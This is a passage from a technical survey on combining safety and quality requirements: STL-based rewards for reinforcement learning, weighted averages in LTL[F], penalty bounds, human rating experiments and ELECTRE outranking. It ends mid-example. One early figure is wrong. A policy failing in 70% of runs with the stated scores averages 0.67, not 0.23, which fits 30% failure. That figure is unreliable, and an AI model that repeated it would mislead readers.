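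Safety requirements need a different remedy. Once a robot has come too close to a pedestrian, no later action can raise the "always" value, so the main reward gives the robot no reason to move back to a safe distance. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore subtract a penalty at every step with a violation, in proportion to its size. This penalty does change the ranking of runs, and a short, deep violation can receive the same total penalty as a long, shallow one. However, they prove that a run that violates the specification has a total reward of at most zero, leaving aside the constant.

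That guarantee covers single runs, whereas a learning algorithm maximizes the average over many. The minimum stops one requirement from making up for another within a run, but averaging lets high scores in some runs make up for failures in others. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that when the environment is random, a policy that usually passes with a large margin and sometimes fails can outscore one that always passes with a small margin. Even a policy that fails in 70% of its runs, scoring −0.1 in those and 1.0 in the rest, averages 0.23 and outscores a policy that gets 0.1 in every run.

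For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) reject expected robustness as an objective in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* and instead maximize the probability that the specification holds. They translate the STL formula into a *reward machine*, which tracks the parts of the specification the run has met so far and gives rewards accordingly. The agent also sees the machine's state, so it does not need to remember the whole run. They prove that a policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 meets the specification with probability 1. In their simulations, this approach produced higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness values than robustness-based rewards did.

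Like a gate, this objective does not depend on how badly a run fails. Bozkurt and colleagues soften this by assuming small random disturbances to each measurement, so a requirement met by a wide margin is more likely to hold than one met narrowly. The margin then affects the objective through this probability.

In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) train an agent without robustness values. They first construct a tube, a region of allowed states that moves and changes size over time, such that any run that stays inside it satisfies the STL formula. The agent's reward then depends on its position relative to the tube. For a round tube, the reward is the radius minus the agent's distance from the centre, which is positive inside and negative outside.

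For a box-shaped tube, Jagabathula and colleagues use a weighted sum of the distances to the nearer wall in each dimension, with a distance counted as negative outside the walls. They say that both versions reward an agent inside the tube and penalize one outside it, but the sum does not guarantee this. Take a box that runs from 0 to 2 in two dimensions, with both weights set to 1. A robot at (−0.3, 1) is outside the box and earns −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, while a robot at (0.3, 0.3) is inside and earns 0.6. Taking the minimum over the dimensions would make the reward positive inside the box and negative outside it, but it would also bring back shadowing.

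## A temporal logic in which requirements can be averaged

Signal temporal logic has one rule for "and", and using a different rule requires changing the logic. LTL[F] lets the specification writer choose a rule each time two requirements are combined. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced this logic in *Formalizing and reasoning about quality* (2013) and described it more fully in *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (2014). They built it on linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for specifying hardware and software that run indefinitely. Time in LTL is a sequence of steps, and a basic statement such as "a request arrives" is either true or false at each step. LTL shares the operators G and F with signal temporal logic, and it also has X, which refers to the next step.

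The F in the brackets has nothing to do with "eventually". It stands for a set of functions that take satisfaction values between 0 and 1 and return another such value, and the specifier can use any of them to join requirements. "And", "or" and "always" work as they do in signal temporal logic, but "not x" is 1 − x, and "if x then y" has the value max(1 − x, y). The weighted average is one of the functions a specifier can add:

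x ⊕[w] y = w × x + (1 − w) × y

### One formula, two behaviours

Almagor and colleagues give the example of a system that should grant every request at once and keep the grant in place for two steps:

G (request → (grant ⊕[3/4] X grant))

Suppose that a single request arrives, at step 5.

- If the system grants it at step 5 and withdraws the grant at step 6, the average is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.
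- If the system grants it only at step 6, the average is 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/4.

At step 5 the "if" part is true, so the implication equals the average. At every other step there is no request, so the implication equals 1. "Always" takes the lowest of these values, so the whole formula scores 3/4 for the prompt but short grant and 1/4 for the late one. With an ordinary "and" in place of the average, both behaviours would score 0.

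The average applies only within a single request. Across requests the minimum still applies, so a system that serves a thousand requests perfectly and one late scores 1/4. The weight can be chosen freely. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) uses 2/3 in the same formula, as does *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019), which extends the logic to several agents with their own strategies.

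### The case for letting the specifier choose

Almagor and colleagues argue that quality is subjective, so the logic should let users state how much importance they give to "security, maintainability, runtime, delays, and more". Users then write the trade-off into the formula, where a colleague can read it and object to it. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, likewise describe the equal average of "this event soon" and "that event late" as a 50-50 trade-off, and allow other ratios.

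Some weights follow from the facts. In one example from Almagor and colleagues, two servers do the same job and one sends twice as many messages, so its quality gets a weight of 2/3. Messages from the two servers matter equally, so the weighted average is the right formula.

*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) objects that designers have to supply the functions themselves and that Almagor and colleagues never justify using the minimum as the "and" for quality. The first objection fairly describes the burden on designers, but a fixed rule is also a choice, made by a logician who has never seen the system. Averaging also has a computational drawback. Almagor and colleagues proved that once a logic has both averages and discounting (a value that shrinks the longer an event takes), no algorithm can decide in general whether a system reaches a given value. Nakagawa and Hasuo showed that an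 algorithm can still find a schedule within any chosen margin of the best.

The more serious difficulty is that the list of things to weigh includes "security". Nobody can count security the way they count messages, and how much protection a given weight provides depends on how the designer uses the resulting number.

### A threshold that forces safety

Let S be 1 if the system behaves safely throughout and 0 otherwise, and let q be a quality between 0 and 1. The averaged specification has the value

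V = w × S + (1 − w) × q.

An unsafe behaviour scores at most 1 − w, which it reaches with perfect quality, so a designer who accepts only values above 1 − w accepts no unsafe behaviour. If w is above one half, this threshold also accepts every safe behaviour. With w = 0.9, for example, the threshold is 0.1 and every safe behaviour scores at least 0.9. With w = 0.3, however, the threshold is 0.7, and a safe behaviour needs a quality above 0.57 to pass.

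This agrees with a general theorem of Almagor and colleagues. For every LTL[F] formula and every set of values, some ordinary LTL formula, possibly exponentially longer, holds exactly when the LTL[F] formula's value lies in that set. Requiring a minimum value is therefore always equivalent to a yes-or-no specification in ordinary LTL.

The argument holds only if safety is either met or not met. Suppose instead that safety is graded, with a pass mark of 0.6 and w = 0.9. A behaviour just below the mark with perfect quality scores almost 0.64, while one exactly on the mark with zero quality scores 0.54, so no threshold on the score separates safe behaviours from unsafe ones. LTL[F] allows any function on these values, so the specifier can fix this with a function that returns 1 when the safety value reaches the mark and 0 otherwise.

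Averaging over time also weakens the threshold, for the same reason that it hides brief violations under the arithmetic-geometric mean. Over 100 steps, a run with one unsafe step can still score 0.991, while a run that is safe at every step but has a quality of 0.5 scores only 0.95.

### How large a penalty must be

Designers often maximize a score without setting any threshold. Compare a safe behaviour of quality q₁ with an unsafe one of quality q₂. The unsafe behaviour scores higher when

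q₂ − q₁ > w/(1 − w).

The ratio w/(1 − w) is the penalty for a violation, measured in units of quality. It is 1 when w is 0.5 and 9 when w is 0.9. Quality scores differ by at most 1, so any w above 0.5 makes the best-scoring behaviour safe, provided a safe behaviour exists and the outcome of each behaviour is certain.

When rewards accumulate over time, the penalty also has to outweigh everything the system can collect before the accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats this case for an environment without chance, where a system that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. An unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and until then the system earns at most r_max per step. A safe action can always earn at least r_min per step for ever. If γ is the discount factor, by which each later step counts for less, the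 safe action is worth more whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 1.7 is enough if the accident follows within 100 steps. If it can take 500 steps, the penalty has to be about 151.

When outcomes are uncertain, a system that maximizes the expected value of the averaged specification weighs each accident by its probability. That expected value is w × P(safe) + (1 − w) × E[q], where E[q] is the expected quality. With w = 0.9, one extra percentage point of failure probability lowers the value by 0.009, and a rise of 0.09 in expected quality offsets this. So even a weight high enough to rule out every certain violation allows the system to accept a small risk in exchange for higher quality.

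In general, if a riskier policy adds d to the probability of failure and g to the expected quality, the safer policy scores higher only if the penalty w/(1 − w) exceeds g/d. For g = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the penalty must be above 10. For the same gain and an added risk of one in a million, it must be above 100,000. Since d can be arbitrarily small, no weight below 1 makes the safer policy score higher in every environment.

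Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, reached a bound of the same form for learning agents. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, since chance may rule out a probability of zero. Their bound on the reward for an unsafe ending is

(R_min − R_max) × D/C, or R_min if that is lower.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step, and D is the longest time, in expected steps, that any policy takes to finish. C, which earlier stood for the penalty, is now the smallest difference between two policies' chances of ending safely. The definition has to leave out pairs of equally safe policies, or C would be zero in most environments. So the bound divides the most reward that can be at stake by the smallest difference in safety, as g/d does. When nothing is random, C is 1. As chance plays a larger role, C tends to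 zero and the penalty grows without limit.

Their practical algorithm sets C to 1 and estimates the rest from what the agent has learned, expecting that each accident will push the penalty up. This is a weakness, because in their four-state example the penalty that ignored C gave the least safe policies. Choosing an enormous penalty also has a drawback, because larger penalties slowed learning in a small grid world with lava, where a random move replaced a quarter of the agent's actions. Designers of driving rewards face the same choice when they set a crash penalty.

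### Three ways to write "safe, and as good as possible"

*Synthesis* is the automatic construction of a system from its specification. A synthesis procedure needs one number for each system, although the system behaves differently on different inputs. That number is the lowest value over all possible inputs in the worst-case setting, and the expected value, given the probabilities of the inputs, in the stochastic setting.

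A specifier could combine safety and quality by averaging them, taking their minimum, or multiplying quality by a safety gate. If safety is yes-or-no, the minimum and the gate are equivalent, because min(S, q) and S × q both equal q when S is 1 and 0 when S is 0. They differ only when safety is graded. Extra safety then raises the minimum until safety equals quality, but safety beyond the gate's threshold doesn't change the gated score.

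The table compares two systems. The careful one never fails and has a quality of 0.5. The fast one fails in 1% of its runs and has a quality of 0.6 in all of them.

| Formula | Careful, worst case | Fast, worst case | Careful, expected | Fast, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, w = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| Gate times quality | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.594 |

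In the worst case all three formulas select the careful system, but they differ when the environment can force quality down to zero, for instance by blocking a robot's route forever. Waiting safely then scores 0 under the minimum and the gate, as does running someone over. The average gives 0.9 to waiting and at most 0.1 to the collision. A specifier who prefers the minimum can get the same protection by raising the lowest possible quality score, as in min(S, 0.9 + 0.1 × q). If no system can guarantee safety, the minimum and the gate score every system 0, so the procedure cannot choose between them. The average then selects the system with the best quality in its worst unsafe run, which hardly anyone would want.

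Under expected value, all three formulas rank the fast system first, and the gate is far more permissive than the average. From a starting quality of 0.5 with no risk of failure, a quality gain of about 0.005 makes up for a one-percentage-point risk of failure under the gate, compared with 0.09 under the average. This is because a failure under the gate loses only the quality of that run.

Almagor and Kupferman give an example of this with the minimum. A hard-drive controller must decide whether to close a connection before it knows whether more data will arrive. Closing at once scores 1 if no data arrives and 0 if data arrives and is lost. Waiting scores 1 if data arrives and 1/2 if it does not. If data arrives with probability p, closing at once has an expected score of 1 − p and waiting has (1 + p)/2. When p is below 1/3, closing at once has the higher expected score, so the procedure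 builds the controller that loses any data that arrives.

Expected value also has a good argument in its favor. In another of their examples, a controller may replace a battery only at stations, which turn up at random. Replacing it at step t of k scores t/k, and passing stations without ever replacing it scores 0. To guarantee a score above zero, the controller must replace the battery at the first station. With 20 steps and a one-half chance of a station at each step, that scores about 0.1 on average. Replacing it at the first station from step 10 on scores about 0.55 on average and fails about once in 2,000 runs. Most people would take that risk with a battery.

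Where the risk is unacceptable, Almagor and Kupferman separate the two demands by maximizing the expected value only among systems whose value reaches a threshold with probability 1. With w = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, this excludes the fast system, and the safe systems are then compared on quality. They also let the threshold apply to a separate safety formula, so that nobody has to pick a weight. Neither version is in a higher complexity class than ordinary LTL synthesis, which already takes doubly exponential time.

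The threshold lowers the expected value. In their example of a server that sends four messages over a noisy channel, an encoded message scores 3/4, and an unencoded one scores 1 if it gets through and 0 if noise destroys it. The formula averages the four. With a 10% chance of noise, the server's options are:

| Messages encoded | Expected value | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
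| Two | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| All four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A threshold of 1/3 lets the server encode only two messages and risk the others, because the threshold applies to an average over messages.

A condition that holds "with probability 1" can still fail in ways that are possible but have probability zero, such as a fair coin never landing heads. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) requires the hard condition to hold for every behaviour of the environment, and minimizes expected cost among the systems that meet it. There may then be no best system. In the paper's example, every system with finite memory that meets the condition has a cost of 10, while systems with unlimited memory can have costs arbitrarily close to 1 but never exactly 1.

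## Experiments on how people combine two graded requirements

LTL[F] lets the specifier choose the formula, and the specifier may already intend "and" to be compensatory. If people ordinarily let a strong rating offset a weak one, an averaging formula could accurately express what they mean. From the late 1970s, Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and his colleagues in Aachen ran experiments on whether people combine ratings this way.

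### Metallic containers

Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno (1979) asked 60 students to rate each of 20 objects as a "metallic object", as a "container" and as a "metallic container". Zimmermann's *Fuzzy Set Theory—and Its Applications* (2001) gives the full data. Each student attended two sessions about three days apart, which made it harder to remember earlier ratings. The researchers treated the students' percentage ratings as rankings and used them to compute a value between 0 and 1 for each object. The table shows eight of the objects, with the values that the minimum and the product predict for "metallic container".

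| Object | Metallic object | Container | Metallic container | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bag | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wine barrel | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Silver spoon | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Car | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Baking tin | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Bathtub | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
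| Container | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The researchers would accept a formula if its predictions correlated above 0.95 with the ratings and had no significant average error. The ratings were on average 0.052 higher than the minimum and 0.134 higher than the product. Both errors were significant, so they rejected both formulas. For 15 of the 20 objects the joint rating exceeded the minimum, whereas a t-norm never gives a value above the minimum.

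The case against the minimum depends on how the researchers built their scales. All three sets of ratings run from exactly 0 to 1, which suggests that the procedure stretched each scale to fill the range. The object called "container" rates only 0.85 as a metallic object but 1.00 as a metallic container, perhaps because no other object in the set was a better metallic container. Dividing the minimum's predictions by the highest of them, 0.847, stretches them in the same way. Their average error then falls from 0.052 to less than 0.001 and their correlation with the ratings is 0.99, so the minimum would meet both of the researchers' conditions. The product's predictions would still be about 0.10 too low.

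Some signs of compensation don't depend on the stretching. The students judged the baking tin, which is more metallic, a better metallic container than the car, even though the car rated slightly higher as a container. The difference was only 0.02. When an object almost completely lacked one property, the other hardly helped. Four objects rated below 0.05 on one property, and none of them rated above 0.03 as a metallic container. Averaging the two ratings equally would have given one of them, the nail, 0.50.

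The students never had to interpret the word "and" either, because German has a single compound noun for a metallic container, *Metallbehälter*.

### Ceramic tiles and the compensatory "and"

In *Latent connectives in human decision making* (1980), Zimmermann and Zysno studied how people judge the quality of ceramic tiles from two criteria. They kept "and" and "or" out of the task. They thought people combine judgements in ways that no word describes exactly, and pick the nearest word when they have to speak. Zimmermann adds that managers' decisions almost always involve some compensation, but rarely complete compensation.

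Their formula, the compensatory "and", blends a graded "and" with a graded "or". The "and" is the product. The "or" is the product's dual, 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which follows from the product by De Morgan's law. In the notation of Turksen (1993), in *Interval Valued Fuzzy Sets and Fuzzy Connectives*, the combined value is

(xy)^(1 − γ) × [1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)]^γ.

The exponent γ runs from 0, which gives the product, to 1, which gives the "or".

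Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004), in *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information*, refitted the tile data and obtained γ = 0.591. (They use γ for the other exponent, so they report 0.409.) With this value, the formula explains 92.5% of the variance in the overall ratings. A tile rated 0.8 on one criterion and 0.6 on the other has a product of 0.48 and an "or" value of 0.92. The formula gives a combined value of 0.48^0.409 × 0.92^0.591, or about 0.71, compared with a minimum of 0.6 and an equal-weight average of 0.7.

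Applied to a vehicle's safety and speed, the fitted formula gives 0.61 when safety is 0.3 and speed is 1.0, and 0.48 when both are 0.5. The less safe outcome ranks higher and would also pass an overall mark of 0.6. A safety value of exactly zero still makes the score zero. The result can also fall outside the range of the inputs, since two values of 0.9 give 0.91 and two values of 0.4 give 0.36.

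Turksen also gives a linear version, (1 − γ) times the product plus γ times the "or". With the same γ, scores of 0 and 1.0 combine to 0.59 instead of 0. Anyone who adopts "the compensatory and" has to check which version they are using, because the two give different results when one requirement fails completely.

Another formula fits the tile data about as well as the original. Gediga and colleagues tried a simple blend, 0.674 times the lower rating plus 0.326 times the higher, and it explained slightly more of the variance (94.2%). Under this blend, a gain of 0.1 on the better criterion makes up for a loss of about 0.05 on the worse one, and (0, 1.0) scores 0.33, whereas the original formula gives a score of 0 whenever one criterion is failed completely.

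The amount of compensation also changed with the material. In the 1980 paper's second data set, based on verbal descriptions, the best blend put 0.924 of the weight on the lower rating. With that weighting, a gain of 0.1 in the higher rating makes up for a loss of less than 0.01 in the lower one.

### Averages and individuals

Zimmermann and Zysno fitted their formula to the respondents' average ratings. Gediga and colleagues use an invented example to show that a rule can describe each person exactly and still fail on the averages. Two people both combine ratings by adding two thirds of the lower rating to one third of the higher. One rates an object 0.9 and 0.1 on the two requirements and the other rates it 0.1 and 0.9, so both arrive at 0.367. Their average rating on each requirement is 0.5, from which the same rule predicts 0.5 instead of 0.367.

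Averaging ratings across people who all use the minimum cannot make them look compensatory. Each person's joint rating is no higher than either of their single ratings, so the average joint rating is no higher than either average single rating. But researchers may still infer the wrong formula and the wrong amount of compensation from the averages.

Gediga and colleagues ran their own experiment to compare the two levels. Sixty students used a sliding scale to rate how well ellipses of various shapes and colours matched a circle, the colour green, and a green circle. Another 25 did the same with red. None of the traditional t-norms fitted the results. The table shows how much of the variance each of three formulas explained in the green condition. Each formula has one adjustable parameter, fitted to the group's averages in the first column and to each person separately in the second.

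| Formula | Average ratings | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory "and" | 97.1% | 44.9% |
| Product raised to a power | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Blend of lower and higher rating | 81.4% | 49.8% |

The product raised to a power of about 0.68 fitted the averages as well as the compensatory "and" did, so Gediga and colleagues see no need for the "or" part. Like the geometric mean, this formula ranks outcomes in the same order as the product. The blend, with about 0.8 of the weight on the lower rating, fitted individuals best but left half of the variance unexplained. Gediga and colleagues leave open which formula governs individual judgement.

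The ratings show limited compensation, much as with the metallic containers. The roundest ellipse scored 49 out of 100 as a circle. In full green, which scored 91 for colour, it scored 60 as a green circle. A green line scored only 13 for shape and 20 as a green circle, whereas an equally weighted average of its shape and colour scores would have been 52.

### Loans, pets and purchases

Zimmermann and Zysno (1983) tested their formula, the compensatory "and", on judgments of creditworthiness. As Zimmermann reports, they drew up a hierarchy of criteria with 18 credit clerks and prepared files for 50 fictitious applicants, each asking for 8,000 marks. One task was to predict a rating of the applicant's security from two items, unmortgaged real estate and other property. Of the formulas tested, the compensatory "and" gave the best predictions, while the weighted geometric mean did badly. However,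 the compensatory "and" had an extra parameter to help it fit, γ, which the researchers estimated from the same data.

Compensation is a sensible rule for that task. A bank can recover its money from a house or from savings, so an applicant with plenty of one needs little of the other. The two requirements are related more by "or" than by "and", even though a form may list them with "and".

The managers also decided whether to grant each loan. The number of approvals per application ranged from 0 to 45, so for many applicants, managers who read the same file disagreed on whether the combination was good enough. Zimmermann concluded that individual managers have considerable room for judgement.

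Psychologists who study concepts have found joint ratings that no t-norm or average can produce. In the best-known example, a guppy is a better instance of "pet fish" than of "pet" or of "fish". *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (2008) measures such departures by subtracting the lower single rating from the joint rating, using data that James Hampton collected in 1988. Hampton found that ratings for phrases such as "pets that are also birds" correlated between 0.90 and 0.97 with a weighted sum of the two single ratings. This is weak evidence for averaging, since the minimum had a correlation of 0.99 on the metallic containers.

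The two concepts in these examples also interact. People expect different things of a pet once they know it is a fish, and a formula that uses only two numbers cannot take this into account. Sentences that do contain the word "and" raise a similar difficulty. *‘The case against fuzzy logic revisited’ revisited* (van Tiel, 2019) discusses the finding that people sometimes accept "the circle is big and not big" when the circle is a borderline case. If "big" is true to degree 0.6 and "not big" to degree 0.4, the minimum gives the sentence 0.4. But any formula that uses only the degrees of the two parts must give "big and not big" the same value as "big and dark" when those degrees are the same. A person who then finds "big and not big" absurd but "big and dark" half true is not using such a formula.

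Studies of choice are closer to how a specification works, because a buyer has to accept or reject something. Park, a consumer researcher at the University of Kansas, compared compensatory linear rules with conjunctive rules, which reject any product that misses a minimum level on some attribute, and disjunctive rules, which accept a product that is outstanding on one. He expected buyers to use linear rules more overall, especially when the choice was complex. He expected them to use the other rules mostly when they were moderately familiar with the product and the choice was simple. The results supported most of the predictions about familiarity. Support for the predictions about complexity was weaker, and the effect on linear rules was in the predicted direction but smaller than expected. On this evidence, people use both kinds of rule, and circumstances influence which one they use.

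### From judgement to specification

Gediga and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed. Gregg Oden's work gave some support to the product, another study favoured the minimum, and others found "overwhelming support for averaging rules". A designer would still have to decide whether a specification should use averaging, even if all the studies had found that people do.

People who rate a baking tin as a metallic container are judging how well it fits a description, and nobody is hurt if they rate a poor fit generously. A safety requirement, by contrast, states what a system may do. People who average when they rate tiles may still refuse to trade any of pedestrians' safety for speed, but the experiments didn't test this. Zimmermann warns that researchers can test such formulas only in specific contexts, and that the results have "limited validity" outside them.

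Compensation can also make some judgements more accurate, but this benefit does not carry over to safety. Oden pointed out that when a rule allows compensation, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If two ratings are both rough signs of the same underlying quality, a high value on one is some evidence that a low value on the other is a mistake, and an average uses that evidence. But a robot's progress towards its destination is not evidence of whether its distance sensor has misread the gap to a pedestrian, so averaging a progress score with a distance score would not correct the sensor's error.

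The data are also scarcest for the cases a safety engineer most needs, where something completely or almost completely fails one requirement. Only four of the 20 objects in the metallic-container study came close to failing one property completely, and for those the students let a high score on the other property make up for almost nothing. The formulas fitted to the tile data disagree about such cases. A designer who cites the tile experiment to justify an averaged safety score would be using evidence from cases where the formulas agree to support applying one of them where they disagree.

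The experiments are more useful as examples of how to ask people about trade-offs. A specifier can show the people responsible for a system pairs of outcomes, such as a safety of 0.3 with full speed and a safety of 0.5 with half speed, and record which they would accept and which they prefer. Their answers may differ, as the credit managers' did, and the specifier would then know that they had meant different things by "and".

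## Outranking methods in decision theory: votes, vetoes and priorities

Decision analysts have asked people to compare pairs of outcomes for decades, and they use the answers in two different ways. Some work out how much of one criterion a person would give up for another and put those rates into a formula. Others, mostly in France and Belgium, ask which criteria favour each option and whether any criterion counts strongly against it. This second group developed their methods partly because they thought good scores should not make up for every kind of bad score.

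### Weights as trade-off rates

The standard formula is the additive value function, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. An option x with levels x₁ to xₙ on n criteria has the value

V(x) = k₁v₁(x₁) + … + kₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each function v converts the levels on one criterion into values, and each constant k converts those values into a common unit. The weighted average is the simplest case. The additive model also covers the product of positive scores, because the sum of their logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as the product. It does not cover the minimum, because when two options have the same level on one criterion, an additive model must rank them the same way whatever that level is. Under the minimum, options with safety scores of 0.9 and 0.6 tie when both have a speed score of 0.5, but the first ranks higher when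 both have a speed score of 1.0.

Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, show how an analyst can find the functions by asking about trade-offs. The analyst describes a sports car that costs €16,500 and has an acceleration time of 29.5 seconds, then asks a student who wants a sports car how fast a €17,500 one would have to be for him to like it equally well. If he says 29.2 seconds, the analyst asks again starting from 29.2, and so on along the scale. In the example, the student would pay an extra €1,000 to get from 31 to 30 seconds, but he would pay the same for an improvement of only 0.3 seconds at 29.5 or 0.2 seconds at 28.9. The function for acceleration assigns equal value to all these steps.

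The constants therefore do not measure importance in the everyday sense, since they depend on the scales. Take two vehicles with scores from 0 to 100 for speed, cost (where a higher score means cheaper) and safety:

- a = (95, 90, 10)
- b = (60, 60, 60)

With equal weights, a wins by 195 to 180, because its combined 65-point lead on speed and cost outweighs its 50-point deficit on safety. If the analyst records cost on a scale from 0 to 50 and keeps the same weights, each vehicle scores 150. To keep the original judgement, the analyst would have to double the weight on cost, though nobody has changed their mind about how much cost matters.

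### Fishburn's definition

The American decision theorist Peter Fishburn formally defined the opposite kind of preference in *Noncompensatory Preferences* (1976). For each pair of options, he lists the criteria that favour the first and the criteria that favour the second. A preference is non-compensatory in his sense if these lists determine the result of every comparison, so two pairs of options with the same lists must have the same result, however large or small the differences on each criterion are.

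The equal average fails this test. Both (0.3, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.6) are faster and less safe than (0.5, 0.5), but the average ranks the first above it and the second below it. The product fails on the same options. The minimum also fails, because it ranks the faster and less safe option lower when comparing (0.3, 1.0) with (0.5, 0.5), but higher when comparing (0.8, 0.5) with (0.9, 0.3). Lexicographic order and a simple majority vote among the criteria both pass.

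A method can pass the test and still allow a failure on one requirement to be offset. Fishburn notes that under his definition one criterion can outweigh each of two others separately but lose to them together. Under a majority vote, a beats b by two criteria to one, and would still win if its safety score were zero.

A weighted checklist of yes-or-no items is non-compensatory by Fishburn's definition, yet ticking three minor items can make up for missing a major one. His definition requires a comparison to depend only on which items favor each option, not on the size of the differences. Two options can differ on a yes-or-no item by only one amount, so the weighted sum meets this requirement. But a safety engineer usually wants to stop gains elsewhere from making up for a shortfall, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

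In *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (multiple-criteria decision making, 1986), the French decision theorist Denis Bouyssou refined the definition into four versions that differ in how they treat criteria on which the options tie. Ties can change the result. Suppose that an option leads on two of five equally weighted criteria, ties on two and trails on one. A rule that ignores ties puts it ahead by two to one. A rule that credits ties to both sides gives four to three, so if three of five criteria are enough for an option to count as "at least as good", each option is at least as good as the other. According to a reviewer, Bouyssou's ultimate aim was apparently a scale that orders procedures by how compensatory they are, and he remained far from it.

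### ELECTRE: a weighted vote with a veto

The best-known method built on votes is ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing the reality". According to *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005), a team at the consultancy SEMA was helping firms choose new activities in 1965 when it noticed serious drawbacks in its weighted-sum technique. The team consulted Bernard Roy, who devised ELECTRE. Analysts have since used ELECTRE methods for decisions such as choosing a highway route in France and managing nuclear waste in Belgium.

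ELECTRE checks a claim about two options, that "a is at least as good as b". If the claim passes, a *outranks* b. The basic version has four steps:

1. Give each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Add up the weights of all the criteria on which a is at least as good as b. The total is the *concordance index*.
3. Compare the index with a threshold, which usually lies between 0.5 and 1 minus the smallest weight.
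4. Check every criterion on which b is better. If b's lead on any of them exceeds that criterion's *veto threshold*, reject the claim.

The first version of ELECTRE used one limit on differences for all criteria, and later versions gave each criterion its own. The analyst then tests the reverse claim, that b is at least as good as a. In the vehicle example, each criterion has a weight of 1/3, the concordance threshold is 0.6, and only safety has a veto threshold, which is 40 points.

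| Claim | Criteria in favour | Concordance index | Largest lead against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is at least as good as b | speed, cost | 0.67 | 50 (safety) | fails because of the veto |
| b is at least as good as a | safety | 0.33 | 35 (speed) | fails the threshold |

The sum ranks a above b, and the vote alone would too. The veto blocks that conclusion but does not make b the winner, because the criteria supporting b carry only a third of the weight. Neither vehicle outranks the other, so in ELECTRE they are *incomparable*. This differs from a tie, in which each option outranks the other.

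In *Outranking Methods*, Bouyssou compares a criterion's weight to a number of votes. The table's concordance indices would stay the same if cost were recorded on a scale from 0 to 50, because they depend only on the order of the scores. A veto threshold does depend on the scale, so an analyst who rescaled safety would have to rescale its threshold too.

Bouyssou also describes how to set a veto. The analyst imagines an option that beats a rival on every criterion except one, where the option has one of the worst levels and the rival one of the best. If the decision-maker still accepts that the option is at least as good as the rival, that criterion needs no veto. Otherwise the analyst narrows the gap until the decision-maker accepts this, and sets the veto threshold slightly above that gap. Bouyssou thinks it makes little sense to look for the "true" values of these settings, because the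 decision-maker is often a state or a firm with only partly formed preferences. He recommends checking whether the conclusion holds across a range of settings.

### What the veto adds, and what it misses

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2001) explain in *A characterization of strict concordance relations* why a weighted vote among criteria needs a veto. It is risky to declare an option better just because the criteria in its favour carry more weight when a rival leads by a very large margin on one criterion.

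The veto depends on the size of a difference, so it violates Fishburn's definition. Consider a third vehicle, c = (75, 75, 35). Like b, it is safer than a but slower and more expensive. Yet a outranks c but not b, because the safety gap is 25 for c and 50 for b.

*An axiomatic approach to TACTIC* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2005) shows that vetoes are only a small departure from voting. TACTIC is a related method that declares one option strictly better than another when the criteria in its favour outweigh those against it by a set factor and no veto applies. Without vetoes, a voting rule of this kind distinguishes at most three classes of difference on each criterion: better, worse and neither. Vetoes raise the maximum to five by adding "much better" and "much worse". An additive value function can distinguish as many sizes of difference as the scale allows.

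A veto limits the gap between two options' scores but sets no minimum score, so it is also not a gate. Vehicle a has a safety score of 10 and still outranks c. If every vehicle scored below 50 on safety, a veto of 40 points could never prevent a from outranking another vehicle.

Later versions soften the cut-off. ELECTRE III gives each claim a credibility between 0 and 1. The credibility equals the concordance index until some gap is large enough to lower it. Suppose a safety gap starts to count against the claim at 10 points and reaches a full veto at 40. With a concordance index of 0.67, the credibility stays at 0.67 for gaps up to 30 points, falls to 0.33 at 35, and reaches 0 at 40. Each credibility still describes a pair of options, so an optimizer cannot use it as a score for a single option.

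### Cycles and detours

When options are compared by votes, they can beat one another in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose an optimizer keeps one vehicle at a time and replaces it whenever it finds another that outranks the current vehicle and is not outranked by it. The optimizer uses the same weights and thresholds as before and starts from (70, 60, 50).

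- It swaps to (50, 70, 60), which is better on cost and safety.
- It swaps to (60, 50, 70), which is better on speed and safety.
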